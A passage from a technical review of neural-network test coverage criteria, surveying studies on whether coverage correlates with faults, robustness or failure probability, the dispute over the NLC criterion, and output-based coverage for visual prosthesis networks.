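The calculations so far allow failures to lie anywhere in the input space. In real networks, failures may lie where coverage helps to find them, and only experiments can show whether they do. Researchers typically build hundreds of test suites, or train dozens of networks, compute a coverage score for each, and check whether the scores correlate with some measure of quality. Earlier work on ordinary software exposed a difficulty that also affects the studies of neural networks. Larger suites tend to have higher coverage and to find more errors, so the two can go together even if coverage itself contributes nothing.

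### Suite size in ordinary software

Suppose a tester compares eight suites, four with 10 tests each and four with 100. Of the small suites, two reach 40% coverage and two reach 50%, and in each pair one suite finds one error and the other finds two. Of the large suites, two reach 80% coverage and two reach 90%, and in each pair one suite finds ten errors and the other finds eleven. The correlation between coverage and errors found is 0.96 across all eight suites, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation, but it is zero within each group of four. A tester with time for 100 tests would therefore find no more errors, on average, by picking a suite with higher coverage.

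Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, looked for this effect in five open-source Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 suites at random from the developers' tests, with 1,000 suites of each size (3 tests, 10, 30, 100 and so on). They measured a suite's effectiveness by the share of mutants it "kills". A mutant is a copy of the program with one small deliberate change, such as a reversed condition, and a suite kills it if at least one test fails. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. They assumed this of every mutant that survived the developers' full suite, which in one program was 35% of all mutants.

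They measured correlation with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of suites in which the suite with more coverage also kills more mutants, minus the share in which it kills fewer. When they ignored suite size, τ lay between 0.79 and 0.95 for all five programs. When they compared only suites of the same size, τ was always lower. It fell from at least 0.80 to practically zero for the date library Joda Time, and from 0.94 to values between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents.

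A suite that runs more code has more mutants it could kill, so Inozemtseva and Holmes also calculated the share of mutants killed in the code that each suite runs. This measures how thoroughly a suite tests the code it runs. Among suites of the same size, this share generally had a low correlation with coverage. Using stricter criteria than statement coverage made almost no difference to any of these results. However, the suites rarely reached very high coverage, and some earlier studies had found a relation between coverage and effectiveness only at that level.

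Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, think that fixing the size in this way is a mistake. Developers grow a suite by adding tests that exercise something new, not by choosing a size and then drawing tests at random. If coverage helps find faults partly because it prompts people to write more tests, then holding the number of tests constant removes part of the effect under study. The number of tests is also a poor measure of effort, since a programmer can merge ten tests into one without changing what they check.

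Their other objection is statistical. Many studies record only whether a suite detects one particular fault, yes or no. The correlation between a yes-or-no outcome and a normally distributed score can't reach 1. If a share $p$ of the suites detect the fault, its maximum is

$$r_{max}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi p(1-p)}}\;e^{-z^2/2}$$

where $z$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. The maximum is about 0.8 when half the suites detect the fault, and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do. For one fault in the Closure compiler, 23 of the 6,068 available tests reveal it. A random suite containing a tenth of the tests has a 91% chance of including at least one of the 23, so the correlation cannot exceed 0.56. The observed correlation between mutants killed and detection of this fault was 0.31, which looks weak against a maximum of 1 and less so against 0.56. This limit does not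 carry over directly to the results of Inozemtseva and Holmes, whose outcome was a share of thousands of mutants. The objection to random suites of fixed size does.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues imitated a developer who follows a coverage criterion. For each of 231 real faults in Java programs, they went through the available tests in random order and kept those that increased coverage, until no remaining test could increase it. At each step they compared the selected tests' chance of revealing the fault with that of the same number of randomly drawn tests. On average, the tests selected by coverage were more likely to reveal it. But when they cut a fault-revealing suite down to a smaller one with the same coverage, the smaller suite often missed the fault. Coverage can therefore help a developer choose which test to add next and still be a poor measure of how well a finished suite reveals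 faults, which is what a safety claim would need it to measure.

### Neural networks: adding adversarial images

Early evidence for neural network coverage also failed to separate coverage from test set size. The papers that introduced multisection and surprise coverage compared a set of ordinary test images with the same set plus one adversarial image for each ordinary one, which doubled its size. Coverage was higher for the larger set, and the researchers took this as evidence that their criteria respond to error-revealing inputs. In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) controlled for size in an experiment on ResNet-20, a photograph classifier. They added either 5,000 adversarial images or 5,000 more ordinary ones to a set of 5,000 ordinary images.

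| Test set | k-multisection coverage |
|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary images | 58.53% |
| With 5,000 adversarial images added | 63.83% |
| With 5,000 more ordinary images added | 64.50% |

The ordinary images raised coverage slightly more than the adversarial ones did, so the increase could come from numbers alone.

The main study used nine combinations of network and dataset, including speech recognition and steering as well as image classification. For each combination and each method of generating adversarial inputs, it used 500 suites of each size (100, 500 and 1,000 inputs), with ordinary and adversarial inputs mixed in random proportions. It then correlated coverage with two outcomes, the share of adversarial inputs in a suite and the share of inputs that the network got wrong. The five criteria that count neurons or sections of their range generally showed no moderate or strong positive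 correlation with either outcome. Of the five, strong neuron activation coverage, which counts neurons pushed above their recorded maximum, did best.

Surprise coverage did better, and its likelihood-based version had a moderate to very strong positive correlation for more than half of the nine combinations. Chen, Yan and colleagues conclude that comparing a network's behaviour on test inputs with its behaviour on training data is more promising than listing which neurons have fired. They also found the measure unstable and hard to set up, because there is no rule for choosing its upper and lower limits.

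How much this result is worth depends on the mixture of inputs, because an experimenter who chooses how many adversarial images go into a suite has largely chosen how many errors it contains. A criterion can then score well by detecting altered images, which is useful but is little evidence that it can find the ordinary photographs that a network gets wrong. In a separate 2019 paper on structural coverage, Li and colleagues examined ordinary inputs and found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of inputs that a network misclassified. According to Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Li's explanation was that adversarial inputs are nearly everywhere in the space that the criteria divide, while misclassified natural inputs are sparse. Tests spread over that space would therefore find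 adversarial inputs easily but natural errors rarely. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) adds that Li's group found coverage no better than simpler methods even for generating adversarial examples.

Other results point the opposite way. In *NPC* (2022), which proposes a criterion based on paths through the network, neuron coverage and multisection coverage increased as a suite contained more natural errors, but did not always increase with more adversarial ones. Usman and colleagues found that coverage under some criteria did not change at all between datasets meant to differ in how well they reveal defects. So whether there is a relation, and whether it is positive or negative, depends on the network, the criterion and the kind of error. Most researchers still judge criteria by how coverage changes with adversarial examples. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron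 Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) warns that this may leave out failures on difficult but ordinary inputs.

### Generating inputs to raise coverage

A tester can also use coverage as a target and alter inputs until more neurons fire. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studied how this affects a test suite. It started from two standard adversarial attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which make small changes to an image that push the network towards a wrong answer. It then added a term to the goal of each attack that rewards even activation across the neurons of a layer. Varying the weight of this term produced 2,095 suites of 100 images each for eight networks. Four of the networks read digits, two classified photographs and two steered cars. All suites were the same size,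 so size could not explain any correlation.

They measured three outcomes. Defect detection was the share of altered images that the network got wrong. For the steering networks, they sorted the angles into bins about 2° wide and treated each bin as a label. Naturalness was measured with two scores that use an image-recognition network to measure how closely a set of pictures resembles real photographs. Output impartiality was high if the network's answers to the test suite were spread evenly over the possible labels. They calculated 64 correlations between each outcome and neuron coverage, and counted a correlation as support if it was at least 0.7 in the favourable direction.

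| Outcome | Strong support for coverage | Unfavourable direction |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Output impartiality | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Both strong results for defect detection came from one digit-reading network under the Carlini-Wagner attack, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.75 at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. Under the PGD attack, the same network's correlations at those thresholds were −0.16 and −0.10. The most consistent evidence for coverage came from a 56-layer photograph classifier, which had correlations of 0.52 to 0.59 at these two thresholds under both attacks. DeepTest, an earlier test generator for self-driving cars, also produced preliminary evidence of a positive relation.

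A plausible cause of the result on impartiality is that some labels activate more neurons than others, so a search for more activation tends to push images towards those labels. *NCCR* (2025) reports a related pattern in three digit-reading networks, where pictures of the same digit activated very similar sets of neurons. It concludes that blindly trying to increase neuron coverage is unreasonable.

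The negative results on defect detection are harder to interpret. The coverage term conflicts with the attack's own goal, and almost any conflicting term would make the attack succeed less often. The average share of images that fooled the network fell from 65% with no weight on coverage to 35% with the largest weight. This is good evidence that a test generator finds fewer errors when it also aims for coverage, but weaker evidence about suites collected in other ways, where nothing forces a trade-off between coverage and errors. Harel-Canada and colleagues do not call neuron coverage useless, but they warn against making it the objective of test generation.

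*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated and extended a 2020 study by Yan and colleagues, using four image datasets and nine networks. It examined DeepHunter, a generator designed to use coverage to guide its search, which applies changes such as rotation, blurring and small shifts in pixel values. Two attacks that ignore coverage and follow the network's gradients (the direction in which changing each pixel increases the error) uncovered more failures than DeepHunter, as Yan and colleagues had also found.

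These generators differ in much besides coverage, so the comparison alone doesn't show that coverage is at fault. In an experiment that isolates coverage better, Yang and colleagues sorted DeepHunter's images into those that had raised coverage and those that had not, retrained networks on one kind or the other, and found no significant difference in the networks' quality. If coverage identified especially informative tests, the images that raised it should have been better training material.

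DeepHunter's failures were still useful, because retraining a network on failures from the gradient-based attacks did not repair them. Nor did retraining on DeepHunter's failures repair the others. Yang's group found the same mismatch when they restricted DeepHunter to changes in pixel values. This counts against the explanation given by Yan and colleagues, who had attributed the mismatch to rotation and blurring, which the gradient-based attacks cannot perform. A developer who used only the more productive attack would therefore miss failures that the other method finds, although the retraining experiment provides no evidence that coverage helped to find them.

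### Counting faults and measuring diversity

All these studies count ten failures with a common cause as ten. A developer usually cares more about the number of different causes, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried to count those. A neural network has no faulty line of code, so they used groups of similar mistakes instead. They collected every training and test image that a network misclassified, and described each by 512 visual features, its true label and the label the network gave it. A clustering algorithm then grouped the images, and each cluster counted as one fault. One digit-reading network misclassified 1,215 test images and 8,055 training images, which formed 85 clusters. To check that clusters corresponded to causes, they retrained two networks on 85% of the images in a cluster and tested them on the rest.

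Their experiment used six network-dataset pairs and only natural images. For each pair and each of five suite sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, they drew 60 random suites and correlated each of seven coverage criteria with the number of faults in the suite. This gave 30 correlations per criterion, or 210 in total. They did the same for two measures of how varied the images in a suite are.

| Measure | Significant positive correlations with faults, out of 30 |
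|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of image features | 10 |
| k-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood-based | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, distance-based | 0 |

Across the seven criteria, 18 of 210 correlations were positive and significant. If coverage and faults were unrelated, chance would produce about five at the 5% significance level the study used. So there may be a weak relation in some of these cases, but no criterion showed it consistently. Likelihood-based surprise coverage, the best performer in the study by Chen, Yan and colleagues, had a significant positive correlation in only 3 of 30 cases when the test suites contained no adversarial images.

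Geometric diversity, which correlated with faults every time, doesn't use the network under test. Another network, already trained on a large collection of photographs, turns each image into a list of numbers that describe features such as shapes and colours. If $V_S$ is the table with one row of numbers for each image in suite $S$, then

$$G(S)=\det\!\left(V_S V_S^{T}\right)$$

The diversity of a set of images is the square of the volume spanned by their feature vectors. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1. If the second image has features (0.9, 0.1) instead, the vectors nearly coincide and the diversity is 0.01. Two identical images have a diversity of 0. Because the measure uses only the images' features, a tester can compute it before running the network under test or labelling any image, whereas coverage requires running the network.

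The correlations were consistent but small. For one of the digit-reading networks they ranged from 0.28 to 0.39, so diversity accounted for roughly 8% to 15% of the variation in how the suites ranked by number of faults. The correlations may be small partly because the clustering only approximates a count of the causes. It also left out between 56 and 213 mistakes per network that belonged to no group.

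In preliminary experiments that Aghababaeyan and colleagues mention in passing, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the misprediction rate, the share of a suite's images that the network gets wrong. They considered this rate misleading because it counts the same fault many times, which is a good reason to avoid it when choosing tests for debugging. But this is the most relevant result for a safety claim, because a failure probability depends on how often each fault causes failures in use. Unlike a count of clusters, the misprediction rate on a representative sample reflects that frequency.

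Other researchers have tried to define coverage directly on the input data. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) compares which combinations of input values appear in different sets of natural inputs, and reports a relation between this kind of coverage and misclassified inputs. It presents the result as a refutation of Li and colleagues, arguing that the data are equivalent to the network's input layer, so coverage of the data is a form of structural coverage. The result counters a general claim that no coverage measure can track natural errors, but it does not support the criteria Li and colleagues had tested, which count hidden neurons. The evidence for input-based coverage is also mixed. Byun and colleagues compressed images into a small number of underlying dimensions and measured coverage there. According to Aghababaeyan,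 their measure was about as good at revealing mispredictions as the neuron-based criteria, and no better for retraining.

### Robustness across one hundred networks

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared networks instead of test suites. They trained 25 networks on digits or photographs and attacked each in three ways. They then retrained each network separately on the adversarial examples from each attack, which gave 75 more networks. For every network, they measured coverage on its dataset's standard test set and computed several robustness scores. The study took over 6,100 GPU hours.

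One robustness measure was CLEVER, which estimates how far an input must move before the network's label can change, so a higher score means a more robust network. Neuron coverage correlated negatively with CLEVER, with Kendall's τ between −0.16 and −0.29. At −0.29, ignoring ties, the network with higher coverage was less robust in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if there were no relation. Strong neuron activation coverage had a weak positive correlation with CLEVER on photographs and none on digits. No coverage criterion had a significant positive correlation with the other robustness measure, a limit on how fast a network's output can change with its input.

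Every network for a given dataset was tested on the same images, so these numbers compare networks. They don't show whether a tester would learn more about a particular network from a test suite with higher coverage. Dong, Liu and colleagues came closer to answering that question by measuring how robustness changed after retraining. They compared this change with the gain in coverage from adding adversarial images to the test set, and found no positive relation for any criterion. Some of their other correlations were positive for some families of networks and negative for others, so a rule learned from one design may fail on another.

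Even a strong link between coverage and robustness would not show that coverage goes with correctness. A network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust by this measure, since no alteration can change its answer, but it is wrong 90% of the time if the pictures come from ten equally common classes. Real networks are less extreme, but a confident and stable mistake on an ordinary road scene would still improve the robustness score.

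### Test inputs that could never occur in use

Many of the failures in these experiments come from images that no camera would have taken. Inputs that cannot occur have probability zero in the operational profile, so failures on them add nothing to the failure probability $\lambda$. Such inputs can still increase both the coverage and the number of errors found in a correlation study.

The toy network shows how easily invalid inputs raise coverage. Its two inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the recorded maximum outputs of its neurons are 1, 1, 1 and 0.2. No permitted input can produce higher values, so boundary coverage stays at zero with valid tests. If a test generator ignores the permitted range and tries (3, 0), neurons A, C and D output 3, 2 and 1.2, all above their maximums, and boundary coverage rises to 37.5%. Adding (0, 3) pushes neuron B above its maximum too and raises coverage to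 50%, the most that any test suite can achieve on this network. In a real network, an unusual but valid input can also exceed the recorded range, and boundary coverage counts it in the same way as an invalid one.

Generators usually have some safeguard, such as limiting how much each pixel can change or allowing only changes that could happen to a real photograph, such as darkening. The naturalness results from Harel-Canada and colleagues suggest that raising coverage works against such safeguards, since 44 of the 64 correlations indicated less realistic images as coverage rose. They left the digit-reading networks out of this part of the study because their scores were designed for photographs with a foreground and a background. An altered image can also change so much that its original label no longer applies. As Yang and colleagues observe, a network's error on a heavily distorted image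 is not necessarily evidence of a poor network, since the oracle may be wrong instead.

Whether an input can occur depends on how the system is used. Criminals trying to get malicious files past a detector will alter them on purpose, so the altered files belong in the operational profile. Their frequency depends on how many attackers there are and how they adapt, which cannot be learned from a test generator. For a road sign that nobody has tampered with, a pattern of tiny changes computed pixel by pixel is so unlikely that its contribution to $\lambda$ is negligible, but a darker or blurred image of the sign may be common.

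### What a strong correlation would establish

Most of these studies correlate coverage with errors found across many test suites on the same network. The network's failure probability in a given use, $\lambda$, is the same whichever suite a tester picks, so these correlations cannot measure a relation between coverage and $\lambda$. Even a correlation of 0.9 with all the impossible inputs removed would not do so. It could only help a tester choose the suite that is likely to expose more errors.

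To study how coverage relates to failure probability, researchers would have to vary the networks, as Dong, Liu and colleagues did, and estimate each network's failure probability on a representative sample of the inputs it receives in use. They would also need networks that fail often enough to compare. The networks Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested were 83% to 88% accurate, so a suite of 100 images contained a dozen or more failures. If a network failed once in a million inputs, all 60 suites of 1,000 images would most likely contain no failures, and coverage could not be correlated with the number of failures.

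Even a strong correlation across networks would give only a rough prediction. Suppose the failure probabilities $\lambda$ of a large group of networks followed a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of ten. Without any information about coverage, an assessor could expect 95% of them to lie within a factor of 91 of the middle value. If coverage had a correlation of 0.3, positive or negative, with the logarithm of $\lambda$, 95% would lie within a factor of 74 of the predicted value. With a correlation of 0.9, far stronger than the relation with robustness that Dong, Liu and colleagues observed, the factor would be about 7. For a predicted failure probability of 0.001, the 95% range would then be 0.00014 to 0.007. The prediction would apply only to networks and test suites produced in the same way as those in the study, so it would not apply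 if a developer started adding tests just to raise the coverage score.

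## The dispute over how to validate a coverage criterion

The correlation studies disagree partly because each used its own measure of success, such as adversarial images, clusters of mistakes or robustness. Anyone who proposes a new criterion must also choose a measure, and researchers have no agreed standard for choosing one. One well-documented dispute concerns Neural Coverage (NLC), which *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) proposed as an improvement on all earlier criteria.

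### Eight requirements and one formula

Yuan and colleagues object to treating neurons like statements in a program. A statement that no test runs cannot affect the result, whereas a neuron below its threshold still contributes to the network's answer. Neurons in the same layer also tend to rise and fall together. They set out eight requirements for a criterion:

| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
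| Describe each neuron's output as a continuous value | A threshold discards most of the information |
| Take account of correlations between neurons | Neurons in a layer process an input jointly |
| Take account of how a layer's outputs are distributed | Networks with different tasks can share a range of outputs but spread them differently within it |
| Respond to density, meaning how crowded each region of outputs is | Outputs in sparse regions are more likely to go with errors |
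| Be able to use the training data | Training determines how the network behaves |
| Allow calculation with matrix operations | This made existing criteria over 100 times faster |
| Update cheaply when a new test arrives | Test generators add inputs gradually |
| Need no settings chosen by the user | Scores change greatly with the settings |

None of the eight concerns whether the score predicts failures. By Yuan and colleagues' count, none of twelve earlier criteria met them all.

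NLC is a measure of spread. For neurons $i$ and $j$ in layer $l$, let $\Sigma^l_{ij}$ be their covariance over the test suite, which is the average of the product of their deviations from their own means. It is positive if the two neurons tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. When $i=j$ it is the variance of a single neuron. These numbers form the layer's covariance matrix. NLC adds up their absolute values, divides by the number of entries, and sums over the layers:

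$$NLC(T)=\sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l}\left|\Sigma^l_{ij}\right|$$

where $m_l$ is the number of neurons in layer $l$. In the toy network with four neurons, the three original tests give variances of 0.22, 0.22, 0.08 and 0. The covariances are −0.11 between A and B and −0.07 between C and each of them. Each covariance appears twice in the matrix, so the absolute values add up to 1.01, and dividing by 16 gives an NLC of 0.063.

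### Ranking test suites in an assumed order

Nobody knows what NLC score a given test suite should have, so Yuan and colleagues built suites they thought they could rank in advance and checked which criteria reproduced the ranking. To test whether the criteria measured diversity, they compared a standard test set with two sets, one larger than the other, made by adding random noise to copies of just 100 of its images. They assumed that the standard test set was the most diverse, followed by the larger noisy set and then the smaller one. To test whether the criteria measured the power to reveal faults, they assumed that adversarial examples should score higher than the test set.

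The table gives results for ResNet50, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each figure is the increase in the score when the suite is added to the training data.

| Suite | NLC | k-multisection, k = 100 (%) | Neuron boundary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, 10,000 images | 1.03 | 8.52 | 0 |
| 100,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 0.47 | 28.37 | 4.85 |
| 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 0.05 | 26.96 | 1.75 |
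| Adversarial examples, Carlini-Wagner attack | 2.4 | 0 | 3.94 |
| Adversarial examples, PGD attack | 22.9 | 0 | 13.83 |

NLC gave the assumed order in every case, including on two other image classifiers, a text classifier and an image generator. Most other criteria gave the largest set of noisy copies the highest score. Yuan and colleagues conclude that these criteria respond more to the number of tests than to their variety. The size of the adversarial sets doesn't explain NLC's result. The sets in the table were nearly five times as large as the test set because they came from the 50,000 training images, but NLC still rose by 8.6 when Yuan and colleagues made PGD examples from the test images instead.

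Boundary coverage was also higher for the adversarial examples than for the test set. To find out why, Yuan and colleagues altered 1,000 test images with the same attacks but kept only alterations that left the network's answer unchanged. They assumed that coverage for these images should be above zero but below that of the full test set. NLC rose by 0.13 or 0.20, depending on the attack, compared with 1.03 for the test set. Boundary coverage rose by 3.33% with the Carlini-Wagner alterations even though none of them caused an error, so it was apparently responding to the alterations rather than to faults.

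They also used the criteria to guide a test generator. The network misclassified 8,716 of the 10,000 images the generator kept under NLC, 1,063 of the 1,817 it kept under neuron coverage, and 4,730 of 10,000 images made with random changes. The comparison with random changes gives NLC an advantage, because the guided generator could try up to 50 changes before keeping one, while the random generator kept the first. The comparison with neuron coverage is fairer and suggests that NLC is a useful guide for debug testing.

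### Adding tests can lower the score

In 2026 Jinhan Kim, Nargiz Humbatova and colleagues published a critique of NLC, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. Two of its five authors, Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped devise surprise coverage, one of the criteria that did worse than NLC in the comparison, but anyone can check their mathematical objections.

They argue that a coverage score must be monotone: if suite $Y$ contains every test in suite $X$, then $Y$ must score at least as high as $X$. Neuron coverage has this property because a new test cannot undo what an earlier one covered. NLC doesn't, because it measures average spread. Suppose two tests give a neuron the activations +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is 100. Two more tests, with activations of +5 and −5, reduce the variance to

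$$\frac{10^2+(-10)^2+5^2+(-5)^2}{4}=62.5$$

The larger suite includes everything in the smaller one, yet its score is 37.5% lower. In the toy network, adding the input (0.5, 0.5), which activates none of the four neurons, to the three original tests also lowers NLC, from 0.063 to 0.045. The score would fall even if this were the only input on which the network fails.

Yuan and colleagues had noticed the problem and proposed updating the score only when a new test increases it, but this rule makes the score depend on the order of the tests. A tester who starts with +10 and −10 gets a score of 100 and then discards +5 and −5. A tester who starts with +5 and −5 gets 25, and then 62.5 after adding +10 and −10. Adding +10, +5, −10 and −5 one at a time gives 72.2.

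To measure this effect, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled standard test sets 20 times and recalculated NLC for three image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the gap was 7.46% to 10.42%. An effect of this size wouldn't reverse the order in the table above, where neighbouring NLC scores differ by a factor of two or more, but it could matter in closer comparisons. In the image generator experiment, for instance, two suites that Yuan and colleagues ranked by NLC had scores only 5% apart.

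If the score were defined as the highest NLC of any subset of the suite, it would never fall as tests were added, and their order wouldn't matter. But a suite of $n$ tests has $2^n$ subsets to check. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues think that a continuous criterion with both properties may be possible, perhaps one that measures volume, though it could take a lot of computation.

Monotonicity makes sense for a measure of progress through a list of targets, but not for an estimate of the failure probability $\lambda$, which must be able to rise or fall as evidence arrives. Test accuracy on a sample from the operational profile falls after a failure and rises after a success, which makes it a better guide to $\lambda$ than any monotone coverage score. Making NLC monotone would improve it as a coverage criterion but would not bring it closer to supporting a safety claim.

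### No maximum, and one number for many patterns

NLC has no fixed upper limit, so it can't be expressed as a percentage. Yuan and colleagues chose this deliberately, because the CIFAR-10 training images alone can bring ResNet to 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.2, after which the score can't guide further testing. They advise pushing NLC as high as possible. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues object that this gives developers no indication of when to stop.

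The lack of a fixed scale also makes it hard to compare networks. An engineer can multiply the weights and biases of one hidden ReLU layer by 10 and divide the weights leading out of it by 10. The network's answers and $\lambda$ stay the same, but that layer's contribution to NLC becomes 100 times as large. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, adding the standard test set raised NLC by 0.61 for one network on CIFAR-10 and by 20,327.5 for another on ImageNet. A developer cannot tell from these increases which network is better tested.

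Another objection is that adding up absolute values loses the pattern of correlations that the covariance matrix contains. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues give two examples for a layer of three neurons:

| Matrix | Variance of each neuron | Covariance, first and second | Covariance, second and third | Covariance, first and third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\Sigma_1$ | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\Sigma_2$ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

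In $\Sigma_1$, the middle neuron is correlated with the other two, which are uncorrelated with each other. In $\Sigma_2$, the outer two are correlated and the middle one is independent of them. The absolute values add up to 16 in both cases, counting each covariance twice, so NLC is the same.

They suggest using the determinant instead, which is 56 for $\Sigma_1$ and 48 for $\Sigma_2$. Like geometric diversity, it measures a kind of volume. It is slower to compute and, as they acknowledge, does not solve the problems of order and monotonicity. It also has its own weakness, because it is zero whenever one neuron gives the same output on every test, however much the others vary. The three original tests of the toy network score zero because none of them activates neuron D.

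Summing over layers causes a similar loss. In all the networks that Kim, Humbatova and colleagues examined, the last layer contributed over 89% of the total. Yuan and colleagues had meant to combine information from every layer, so this is a problem even if deeper layers represent more meaningful features. The critique recommends reporting each layer separately, but one suite may then score higher than another on some layers and lower on others, so the scores would not rank the two suites overall.

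### Objections to the assumed order

A formula without these faults would still need a fair test, and Kim, Humbatova and colleagues reject the test that Yuan and colleagues used. Whether one suite is more diverse than another depends on what the tester measures. Two photographs that look alike to a person can produce very different activations, so noisy copies of 100 images may produce varied activations in the network.

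They tried to show this by choosing 100 representative CIFAR-10 images and making noisy copies of them. The copies' average activation pattern was very close to that of the full test set, while the average for copies of 100 images from a single cluster was over 100 times further away. Another measure groups images into clusters and counts how many a test suite reaches. By this measure, 40 well-chosen images reached as many clusters as all 10,000. These results show that a small set can match a large one by some measures, but not that noisy copies are more diverse than real images. Most people would probably still call the real test set more varied.

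The objection to the other assumption is stronger. A suite of only adversarial examples finds many faults but leaves ordinary inputs untested, so it isn't clear that its coverage score should be higher. In conventional software, one test that triggers a crash usually has lower coverage than a complete suite that triggers none.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues also dispute the claim that altered images are weak tests if the network's output is still correct. Such images lie closer to the point where the output changes, so they may catch faults that appear when developers retrain the network. In a preliminary experiment with 101 mutants (networks with deliberately introduced faults), the ordinary test set detected 44 and the altered images detected 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it doesn't support the assumption that they are worse.

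Yuan and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The critique proposes other ways to judge a criterion, such as checking how its coverage score changes as a test suite grows, or whether the score correlates with the number of real or artificial faults detected. The field still lacks a comprehensive collection of real faults for this purpose. These proposals would better test whether a criterion is useful for debugging, but they also do not measure how often a fault would cause a failure in use.

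### What other researchers have measured

The disagreement extends beyond NLC. Guo and colleagues tabulated how the papers in their 2025 review evaluated coverage criteria. The main entries include the following, and one paper can count towards several.

| What researchers examined | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Effect of the criterion's settings | 16 |
| Effect of the choice of layer | 10 |
| Change in coverage when error-revealing inputs are added | 9 |
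| Running time | 9 |
| Change in coverage as suites grow | 7 |
| Coverage of ordinary and error-revealing inputs | 6 |
| Coverage of suites with more or less varied features | 6 |
| Correlation with error detection | 5 |
| Coverage of same-sized suites with more error-revealing inputs | 5 |
| Correlation with robustness | 2 |
| Correlation with fairness | 2 |
| Correlation with rewards in reinforcement learning | 2 |

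The most common entry concerns the criterion itself rather than anything it might predict. No entry uses the failure rate under an operational profile as the outcome. Rewards in reinforcement learning are the closest, since they measure how well a system achieves its goals while it operates. One study that used rewards found that they were negatively correlated with coverage and used this to look for errors.

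Accuracy appears in a separate table, on methods for reducing test suites. Two studies checked whether a network had nearly the same accuracy on a reduced suite as on the full one. One of them also correlated the error in the accuracy estimate with the difference in coverage, and found that earlier reduction methods left out some classes of input, which made the estimates worse. The other study's method, DeepReduce, first picks a small suite with the same neuron coverage as the full one. It then adjusts the suite until the network's outputs have a similar distribution on both, so its accuracy estimates don't rely on coverage alone. Both studies estimated accuracy on an existing test set, which may differ from accuracy in use.

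Guo and colleagues conclude that there is no consensus on how to evaluate coverage criteria. They call for standard protocols and for datasets that resemble the conditions in which people will use the systems. Such datasets would be a step towards an operational profile if they also reproduced how often each condition occurs.

### Counting kinds of unsafe output

One way to bring coverage closer to safety is to measure it on a network's outputs instead of its internal activity. *Fuzzing the brain* (Downing, Peng and colleagues, 2025) does this for visual prostheses, which send electrical pulses to the retina or the brain to restore some sight to blind people. A neural network turns each camera image into a pattern of pulses. The pattern is unsafe if it exceeds a limit on the charge from one electrode, the total current or the number of active electrodes. A pulse that is too long to fit its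 frequency also counts as a violation. These limits provide a clear oracle, which most image classifiers lack.

Their main coverage score uses the ratio of each quantity to its limit. If the limit on total current is 6 milliamperes, as it was for the retinal networks, an output of 4.5 has a ratio of 0.75 and an output of 9 has a ratio of 1.5. The tester divides a range of ratios into $K$ bins and counts how many the tests reach:

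$$Cov(S)=\frac{\text{number of bins reached}}{K\,(|V_A|+|V_E|\,|I|)}$$

Here $V_A$ is the set of limits on the whole device, $V_E$ the set of limits on single electrodes, and $I$ the set of electrodes. The retinal device has 225 electrodes and two limits of each type, so there are 452 ratios. With ten bins per ratio, the list would have 4,520 items. Another score counts the limits that the tests have broken at least once.

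Downing and colleagues used these scores and several older ones to guide a search that rotates, blurs and otherwise alters images. In the same running time, the search found more violations, and more varied ones, with their main score than with neuron coverage or random images. They warn against simply counting violations, because a search can find one violation and produce thousands of near-copies of it. A method that did this found the most violations but scored very poorly on diversity.

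The coverage score avoids rewarding these copies, but it still doesn't measure how often a network exceeds a limit. Suppose one network exceeds the current limit on one camera image in ten and another on one in ten million. A thorough search could reach the same bins on both and give them the same score. At 30 images a second, the first network would exceed the limit three times a second and the other about once in four days of continuous use. The share of violations among the test images can't provide an estimate of either rate, because the starting images came partly from the networks' training data and partly from ImageNet, and the search then altered them to find problems.

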